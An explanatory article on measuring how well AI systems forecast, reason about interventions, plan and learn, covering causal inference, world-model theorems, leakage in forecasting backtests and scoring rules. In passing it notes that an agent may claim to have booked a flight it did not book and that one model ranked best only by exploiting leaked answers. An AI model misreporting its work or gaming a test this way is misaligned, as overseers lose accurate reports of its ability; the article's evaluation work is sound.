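# Measuring how well AI systems predict, plan and intervene

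## What predicting, planning and intervening mean

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it tasks and scoring the results. Many tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems and translations, have settled answers, but others concern future events. An evaluator may want to know whether a system can forecast events, work out what an action would cause, choose actions that reach a goal, and learn from the effects of its actions. Developers care about these abilities because they sell systems that act on their users' behalf, and regulators care because the same abilities could do damage. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that may give rise to large-scale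 risks. It lists the ability to learn new tasks separately.

Most of the systems in question are language models, or agents that run on them. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue text it is given, which lets it answer questions, write code and give probabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that autonomously pursues goals, uses tools such as a web browser, makes decisions in a loop and chooses how to do the task. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, writes guidance for outside testers of AI.

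### Four questions about a headache

Suppose someone wakes with a headache and wants to predict whether it will be gone by their meeting at two. They need an unconditional forecast, which is a probability with no condition attached. They can sensibly base it on how long their headaches usually last.

An interventional forecast, also called a causal forecast, is the probability of an event if someone makes a stated change. An example is the probability that a person's headache will be gone by two if they take an aspirin now. The aspirin's estimated effect is the difference between this forecast and the forecast if they don't take one. The unconditional forecast is neither of these, because it already allows for the chance that the person takes an aspirin.

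Planning means finding the actions that will get them to the meeting with a clear head. They might take the aspirin, eat, sleep for an hour, or ring a colleague and move the meeting to four. Order and timing matter, because a nap that cures the headache doesn't help if it runs into the meeting. A planner has to compare interventional forecasts for whole sequences of actions, so it needs a way to predict how its surroundings will respond, which researchers call a world model.

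The results of past actions can be misleading about what those actions cause. Suppose this person takes aspirin only for the worst headaches. Their record will then show aspirin going together with long headaches, and a careless reader would give up a drug that works.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who worked out much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about seeing, and "What if I take aspirin?" is about doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining, because answering it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin. A model that can answer questions about imagining can also answer questions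 about doing and seeing, but observations alone cannot settle a question about doing. Planning has no level of its own, and is best thought of as a search through answers to questions about doing.

### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable means finding out its value without changing whatever produced it, while intervening on it means setting its value from outside. Probability theory has long used P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we see x. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y given that someone sets X to x. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes setting X this way as "overriding its natural causes". In Pearl's example, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices tomorrow, because customers may have faced quite different conditions when prices rose before.

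A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that we observe another, whatever caused the observed event. It is easy to confuse with an interventional forecast, and the following example shows how large the resulting error can be. A hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Got the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
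|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The bottom row looks damning: 50% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it. Yet among severe patients the drug adds ten percentage points, and among mild patients it adds ten as well. The trouble is the mix. Four in five of the patients who got the drug were severe, against one in five of those who went without, and the observed rates carry those weights:

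P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, or to no one, the doctors' habit of picking out severe cases would stop mattering. The weights would be those of the whole hospital, half and half:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

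The general method is the adjustment formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of a third variable z, here severity. It takes the recovery rate among patients who got the drug in each severity group, then averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of all patients. Ordinary conditioning differs only in weighting each group by its share of the patients who got the drug, P(z | x).

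Both pairs of numbers are correct. An insurer who knows only that a patient was billed for the drug should forecast a 50% chance of recovery, because the prescription is evidence of how ill the patient is. A health minister deciding whether everyone should have the drug should forecast 65%. The question "how likely is recovery if the patient gets the drug?" could mean either forecast, so it is ambiguous as a test question. A planner that mistook the observed recovery rates for the drug's effects would withhold the drug, and ten fewer patients in every hundred would recover.

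Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This is possible only if the age distribution of cases differed between the two countries.

Splitting the data into groups sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) describes a variant in which the third variable is blood pressure and the drug itself changes it. The numbers in the hospital's table stay the same, but "severe" becomes "high blood pressure after treatment" and "mild" becomes "low". The drug now puts four in five of the patients who take it into the group with the lower recovery rate, and (if nothing else influences both treatment and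 recovery) the bottom row gives the right answer: 50% recover if everyone takes the drug, and 70% if no one does. The same thousand records support opposite decisions in the two situations, so choosing correctly requires more than the records. It requires a causal model, a description of which variables directly affect which, and how, from which one can compute the results of interventions. Pearl's rule for a single third variable is that splitting by it gives the right answer if the treatment does not affect it and it blocks every indirect route by which something other than the treatment's own effect could link treatment to outcome.

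So the 65% figure depends on the assumption that severity is the only thing that influences both the prescription and the recovery. If the doctors also favoured younger patients, 65% could be wrong. As Pearl points out, data on just these three variables cannot test this assumption. A randomized trial removes the need for it. When a coin flip decides who gets the drug, both groups have roughly the same mix of severe and mild patients, and of every other trait, recorded or not. The difference in recovery between the groups then estimates the drug's effect.

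Acting thus provides information that watching cannot. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs the level of seeing with supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a system fits patterns in data it receives. It pairs the level of doing with multi-armed bandits, problems in which a system repeatedly picks among options and learns only the payoff of the option it picked. In 2018 Pearl concluded from his hierarchy that the learning systems of the day could not reason about interventions. The hierarchy does not rule out such reasoning in a system that reads the published results of trials or runs its own experiments.

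Even a perfect trial yields only averages. Nobody can take a patient who got the drug and rerun the same week without it, so nobody observes whether the drug cured that patient. Pearl writes this kind of counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. No possible data set contains counterfactuals, which is the main reason causal forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones.

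### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system that can work out the 65% may still not act on it. Evaluators therefore separate capability, what a system can do under stated conditions, from propensity, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by age or gender. The bias makes its allocations poor, although it can find the best one when age and gender play no part.

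Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. More capability should never lower the chance of success. In the standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on a test item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half where ability equals difficulty. But a propensity can be too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with the ideal range near the top.

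A choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 illustrates the difference between capability and propensity. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A timid system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, even if both can calculate these averages. In tests on six families of language models, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The European code also treats capability and propensity separately, and it adds a heading for "affordances", such as the tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it. A model's influence over events also depends on these affordances.

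The word "can" is ambiguous even without propensities. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. It has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Whether it "can" do the task depends on which of these the user needs, so a claim of capability is incomplete without the number of attempts. A single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, since it may come from an unlucky run, an ambiguous question, or a grading program that misread the answer. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items.

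### The parts of a test

Every test has a task, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. In a hospital, for example, the input might be a patient's chart and the output a probability of recovery.

Scoring an output requires ground truth, the correct answer or true probability to compare it with. For a forecast about one patient, the ground truth is whether that patient recovered. The drug's effect is harder to establish, and the 65% above is certain only because the example stipulates everything. Pearl's paper on Simpson's paradox suggests a way to get such certainty from a simulation. A challenger simulates a population whose data show a reversal and tells an analyst the story behind the data. The analyst guesses whether the combined or the separate figures give the true effect,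 and the challenger checks the guess against a randomized trial run inside the simulation.

Ground truth can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. In another benchmark, some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the grading program checked one particular location. Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agent when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts.

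The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a model with web search and the same model without it count as two different test subjects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with a prompt that doesn't suit it reveals little about what it could do with a better one. It tells evaluators to try out prompts and settings first on items they leave out of the final score. Otherwise they would be tuning the system to the questions meant to test it.

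A baseline is a simple method or a human group whose score gives a system's score its meaning. Suppose a system predicts which of the hospital's patients will recover, and is right 60% of the time. Since 600 of the 1,000 recover, a rule that predicts recovery for everybody does just as well. A slightly better rule predicts recovery for mild patients only, and it is right for 410 mild patients and 310 severe ones, or 72% of the total. A system has to beat 72% before it deserves credit for more than reading the word "severe" on a chart. (Probabilities, as opposed to yes-or-no calls, need scoring rules of their own.)

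Tests of prediction, planning and intervention can all be spoiled by leakage, which happens when information about the answers reaches the system before or during the test. Test questions may end up in the text a model learns from, or the model may look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. Forecasting tests built on past events are especially vulnerable because news archives may contain the outcomes. The usual defences are to cut internet access where the task does not need it and to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a testing programme that keeps its test data secret from developers.

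An evaluator has to observe different things for different abilities. To measure planning, the evaluator has to check the result of the agent's actions, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the airline's database, because the agent may say it booked the flight when it didn't. To measure learning, the evaluator has to compare performance before and after feedback, because the system may have performed just as well before it received any.

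| Ability | Question | What an evaluator must observe to score it | In the headache case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | What will happen? | An outcome: whether the event occurred | Whether the headache is gone at two |
| Forecasting the effects of an action | What would happen if someone did X? | A counterfactual: the result with X and the result without it. Only one is visible in any single case, so evaluators compare randomized groups or use a simulation | Recovery times in two groups of people, after a coin decides who takes aspirin |
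| Planning | Which actions reach the goal? | A completed goal, checked in the final state of the world | The person is at the meeting with a clear head |
| Learning from results | What do the results of past actions show? | A change in behaviour after feedback, measured against behaviour before it | After several trials with and without aspirin, the person treats the next headache differently and it passes sooner |

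## How the abilities depend on one another

An evaluator with a limited budget would like to use one test to measure several abilities. For example, they might want to know whether a system that forecasts elections well can also work out what a new tax would do, or plan a campaign. Computer scientists have proved a few theorems about when one of these abilities guarantees another. The theorems are exact, but they describe idealised systems in idealised environments, and language models only partly fit this description.

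### What observation leaves open

A live video shows two coins, X and Y, with a new result every minute. Each coin shows heads half the time, and the two always match. A viewer soon learns that P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1, where X=1 and Y=1 mean heads, and can then forecast Y from X without a mistake.

At least two mechanisms fit the video. Perhaps X lands at random and a magnet turns Y to match it, or perhaps a hidden third coin sets both. Now suppose someone reaches in and turns X to heads:

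P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1, if X sets Y

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5, if a hidden coin sets both

More video won't help, because both mechanisms produce the same video. Touching a coin will. If someone turns X to heads ten times and Y shows heads every time, the hidden coin becomes hard to believe in, since it would produce that run only once in 1,024 tries. (Some benchmarks hide a causal model and score how well a system chooses such experiments.)

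The coins are a typical case. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about doing. Experiments likewise almost always leave some question about imagining unsettled. "Almost every" means that a model with randomly drawn probabilities has zero chance of being an exception. The theorem concerns data alone, so adding assumptions about what causes what can still make these questions answerable, as the adjustment formula showed for the hospital.

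A perfect record on ordinary forecasts therefore doesn't prove that a system can forecast the effects of actions. The theorem doesn't prove that it can't, either, since the system may have learned from reports of experiments, so the evaluator has to test for this skill separately. Being able to forecast the effects of actions also doesn't prove that a system can make ordinary forecasts. Someone may know how turning a coin X affects Y without knowing how often X lands heads by itself.

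Evaluators run into the same limit when they watch an AI system. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. New patients then arrive who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system might have either of two internal models, which agree on everything observed so far. Under one model, the new patients do well 80% of the time with treatment 1 and 20% of the time with treatment 0. Under the other, they do well 40% of the time with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The system's choice depends on which model it has, and an evaluator cannot work that out from its past behaviour. An evaluator can sometimes rule out a choice, mainly when that blood pressure level was already common among the old patients.

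### Adapting to change takes a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system needs causal knowledge to keep choosing well after its surroundings change.

In their setting, a system observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff U. Its regret is the average payoff it loses by not making the best possible decision. Richens and Everitt require this regret to stay within a bound δ after every shift σ in a certain set:

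E[U | system's decision, σ] ≥ E[U | best decision, σ] − δ

The set of shifts is very large and includes every local intervention on every variable in the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding two to it, or swapping heads for tails. The set also includes every mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The system knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to practise.

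The proof makes two further assumptions. The decision must not alter the variables that determine the payoff, just as a bet doesn't alter a coin toss. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise a system could always make the same choice without any knowledge of the environment.

Given all this, someone who sees only the system's decisions can reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff. For example, suppose the system bets on Y in the two-coin case, winning $3 for a correct bet on heads and $1 for a correct bet on tails. The unknown is p = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), which is either 1 or 0.5.

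1. Turn X to heads. A system with no regret bets on heads, because 3p is greater than 1 − p.
2. Turn Y itself to tails. The system bets on tails.
3. Mix the two: turn X to heads with probability q, and otherwise turn Y to tails. The chance that Y shows heads is now qp, so the system changes its bet where 3qp = 1 − qp, which gives q = 1/(4p).
4. Try many values of q, find the switching point and solve for p. A switch at 25% means that p is 1, so X sets Y. A switch at 50% means that p is 0.5, so a hidden coin sets both.

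The full proof repeats this for each variable in turn, holding the others fixed. If the system's regret can be as high as ten cents, it may switch anywhere from 22.5% to 27.5% under one mechanism and from 45% to 55% under the other, so the two are still easy to tell apart. In general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the reconstruction may omit the weakest causal links.

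This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions after an intervention already carry information about interventions. Together the two results imply that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no method can produce a system this robust from them. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after a shift.

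A test of adaptation across all these shifts would therefore also test causal forecasting. Real tests include only a few shifts, and a system can pass them with much less complete causal knowledge. The theorem also doesn't cover tasks in which the system's actions change its surroundings. Such tasks make up most of what agents do, and Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to them.

### Reaching many goals takes a predictive model

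Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must have a world model if it reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that an agent can simply react to what it senses because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. Researchers also apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

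For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Here n is the goal depth and δ is the failure rate. An example with a robot and a sticky door shows how the agent's choices reveal a world model. The door opens on 70% of pushes, but the evaluator doesn't know this figure. The evaluator tells the robot to turn left or right, then push the door 100 times, returning to the same spot each time. The robot succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most r times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than r times.

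When r is 50, turning right is the better choice, because the door will very probably open more than 50 times. When r is 90, turning left is better. A capable robot switches near r = 70, and 70 out of 100 is the evaluator's estimate of the door's probability. Doing this for every combination of state, action and next state yields the whole model. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

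√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and an agent with δ = 0, this bound is about 0.20 at a goal depth of 11 and 0.065 at a depth of 101. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the bound at depth 101 is only 0.09. Success at long tasks is therefore stronger evidence of a good world model than a high success rate at short ones. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a 1% probability, the bound at depth 101 is 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself, so a very capable agent may know almost nothing about rare accidents.

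The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. An agent that has to open one of two doors with a single push only needs to know which door is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 70% and 40% or 99% and 98%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract even a rough model from such an agent's choices. A benchmark of single-step tasks therefore provides little evidence of whether a system can predict its surroundings.

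Reaching many goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Suppose an agent can press a button that tosses both coins again. It can learn that the coins will match, and plan accordingly, without knowing whether X sets Y. Its plans may fail once someone starts turning X by hand. An evaluator who varies only the goals will miss this weakness, so a test of robustness has to vary the environment too.

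### How far the theorems reach

The assumptions of the 2025 theorem fit language models poorly. The theorem requires an agent to see the full state of its environment, but an agent booking a flight sees a web page, not the airline's database. It also requires that transition probabilities stay fixed, although prices and websites change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, although it can't unsend an email. Near-optimal performance is the hardest condition to check, because calculating δ requires the best achievable success rate, which nobody knows for most office tasks.

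Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the formal guarantee was useless. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with goal depth at the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

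Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent can achieve at least half the best possible success rate on an either-or goal by tossing a coin to decide which half to pursue, and nothing about the environment can be learned from its choices.

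The extension to partial views is limited because its proof uses goals with no deadline. Wandering at random achieves these goals as well as any strategy, so the result covers even an agent that sees nothing. The agent only needs to know which half of the goal is more likely to come true. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized, and most real tasks have deadlines. The goals must also refer to the true state of the world, so the result does not cover goals about what the agent observes.

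Even where the theorem holds, it proves only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent plans with it or could state it when asked. So an agent might do badly on written forecasting questions about an environment that it handles well. An agent may also know its environment but plan so badly that its choices don't show what it knows.

A 2022 experiment cited by Richens and Everitt provides more direct evidence. It examined a language model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity encoded the state of the board. When the experimenters altered that encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. Learning to predict moves had produced a usable model of the game, though Othello has fixed rules and a fully visible board.

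These theorems concern what a system can do with what it already knows, not how it learns by acting. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, measure that learning. A system that fails immediately after a change may recover within an hour, and the theorems don't predict how fast it recovers.

### From a good model to a good plan

A system with an excellent world model can still plan badly, partly because there can be too many plans to check. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Practical planners have to skip nearly all of them, so planning well depends on choosing which ones to check.

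Another reason is that errors compound. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A gain in one-step accuracy that might look trivial on a prediction benchmark can therefore make a large difference to a long plan. Search makes prediction errors more harmful because it favours plans that the model overrates.

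Experiments can test whether causal knowledge helps in practice. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) compared language-model agents that used different world models. One kind, the sequence world model, learns from past records which states tend to follow others. For example, it might learn that shipping usually follows a payment update.

In simulations that varied the strength of a hidden common cause, the sequence model's mean squared error rose from 0.04 without the hidden cause to 16.3 at full strength. The error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. The gap widened as the models predicted further ahead and narrowed when the observed action was more informative about the hidden cause.

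Song and Cai then tested agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their method, CausalCompose, looks for actions in one part of a system that repeatedly precede changes in another. It uses these links to predict the effects of a proposed action, and makes the agent revise the action if a prerequisite is missing.

| Tasks completed | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
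|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Sequence world model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose did best on all three, and on two of them the sequence model did worse than no world model. Yet the true causal structure by itself added less than one percentage point on ALFWorld. In a separate τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the causal structure unchanged. Much of the benefit evidently depends on whether the agent uses the causal knowledge it has, and CausalCompose's lead may come as much from its checks on actions as from its causal knowledge.

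The differences are also uncertain. On a single run of ALFWorld's 134 tasks, chance alone typically moves a success rate by about four percentage points, and Song and Cai advise against treating results as precise rankings when they lack confidence intervals. The simulations are firmer evidence that ignoring hidden causes ruins predictions about actions. The agent tests suggest that correcting those predictions is only part of making an agent act well.

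## Writing and scoring forecasting questions

Unconditional forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to score, because the outcome eventually becomes known. An evaluator still has to find questions, word them, choose a scoring rule, and compare forecasters fairly when they have answered different questions. A mistake in any of these steps can easily affect the results more than the differences between the leading systems do.

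### Where the questions come from

The cleanest questions concern events that haven't happened yet, because their answers don't exist and so can't leak. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or an average serves as the crowd's probability, and from regularly updated datasets, such as counts of protests by country. In the original design, AI developers received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to answer.

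The drawback is the wait, since some ForecastBench questions run for ten years. A developer who wants to know this week whether a new prompt helps can't use them. ForecastBench partly addresses this by scoring open market questions against the latest crowd forecast. This gives quick results, but until a question resolves, it rewards agreement with the crowd even where the crowd is wrong.

The alternative is a backtest, which uses questions about past events and limits the system to information from before a chosen date. A backtest takes hours, and a developer can repeat it after every change. Its weakness is leakage. (Simulated worlds, such as the games in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), are both fast and clean, though skill in them may not carry over to real events.)

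### How answers leak into a backtest

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Answers can leak through training, because a model's training data may include information from after its stated knowledge cut-off, the date at which the developer says the data end. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. Asked when the American and Chinese presidents met that year, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When told that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The model's release date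 is a safer limit than the stated cut-off, as long as nobody has put newer facts into its standing instructions.

A common check for this kind of leakage compares a model's accuracy before and after its cut-off. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five were still more accurate on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which auditors would read as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cut-off, and the paper proved that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

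Separating legitimate knowledge from memorized answers takes evidence from outside the test. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually over time, while memorized answers stop at the training cut-off, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. An evaluator can also compare the model with a similar one with an earlier cut-off, but if the comparison model is too weak, the leakage will look larger than it is. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a jump at the cut-off in one case and no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious.

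Even partial leakage distorts scores a lot. Suppose a model would give 40% without leakage to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to the perfect score of 0.

Web search is the other main way answers leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 past questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, while others showed current headlines beside an old article or gave the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by leaving an event out. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the United States and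 Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it answers a question about whether there would be a war by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 questions for which Google's search results had revealed the answer. The model scored 0.11 when given the leaky pages and 0.24 when given clean ones, which was no better than its score without any pages. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because these 93 were the worst cases.

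Removing the leaky pages doesn't fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article updated after publication may originally have pointed towards the wrong answer, so deleting it makes the question easier. Search engines also rank old pages by what became important later. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about American politics, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

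These problems undermined a prominent 2024 claim. Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced that language models were superhuman forecasters after their system got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd. Critics reported that the result did not hold up on other questions, and suspected problems with both the model's true cut-off and Google's date filter. The system had also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before a statistical correction that Phan and colleagues did not apply to the crowd's forecasts.

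In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) took much more care. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several search agents on each question, uses a supervising agent to settle their disagreements, and then moves the probability away from 50%. In a backtest it scored about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for leaks and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained one. One search limited to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

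This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the test removes only the leaks that the checking model catches. In a hand check of 502 search results, the model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, in which leakage was impossible, and the system scored 0.100 against 0.111 for market prices. Only 64 questions had resolved, too few to show whether the system and the market differed in accuracy.

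Their report also shows that leakage can change how models rank. When they tried other models in the same system, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best, but only because it was better at exploiting leaks. They found that 17% of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

The most promising remedy is to save the web pages when the question is written. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes *Bench to the Future 2*, which stores about 10,000 pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025. Agents search this frozen collection instead of the live web, so systems tested months apart can use the same evidence. This prevents agents from finding later information through search, but they may still have learned it in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cut-off of January 2026, appeared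 to have information from after October. Evaluators therefore have to build a new collection for each generation of models. Ranking may also remain a problem, because El Lahib and colleagues note that the search tool built for the benchmark's first version orders the stored pages by Google's current rankings.

### Wording the question

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, rules for what counts as a yes. One question from Liptay and colleagues was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The criteria define "nationwide", count seven days as 168 continuous hours, require reports from two reputable news outlets, and exclude strikes that began before the window, such as the two-week strike the union began on 13 October. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 first concluded that this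 strike settled the question, then ruled it out because of its start date. Its final forecast was 72%, and no qualifying strike took place.

Evaluators who write questions after the events have happened tend to give away the answers. One question in a set generated from news articles was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on four-option questions from this set. Without any news to read, the model answered up to 80% of new questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

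The time horizon can leak an answer as well. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question in 2021. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. A backtest avoids this leak if it uses only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. Backtests also favour short horizons, because the events must fall between the model's cut-off and the test date. Skill at predicting next week may not extend to next year. ForecastBench asks each dataset question at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, so that evaluators can eventually compare accuracy across them.

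Questions that depend on the same event cause a different problem, because a forecaster who gambles on that event can outscore an honest one. For example, a hidden switch might set the chance of heads at either two thirds or one third, with equal probability, for all of a hundred coin tosses. The honest forecast for every toss is 50%, which scores 0.25. A gambler who always says 67% scores about 0.22 if the switch favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. The gambler does worse on average, at 0.28, but beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If a second gambler always says 33%, one of the two gamblers will almost always beat the honest forecaster.

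Paleka and colleagues note that the result of an American presidential election affects the answers to many questions about the following year. A leaderboard will therefore tend to overrate whichever system happened to favor the winner. Testing over several separate periods reduces the effect of this luck.

The evaluator has to choose between yes-or-no questions and numeric ones. "Will inflation exceed 3%?" is easy to score, but 3.1% and 9% count as the same result. A numeric question asks for a probability distribution over all possible values, which contains more information and needs a different scoring rule.

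### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows their expected penalty for four possible answers under three scoring rules, where lower is better.

| Answer | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
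| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | **0.30** | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration: the best answer is 100%, which the forecaster doesn't believe. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for answering q when the true probability is p is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

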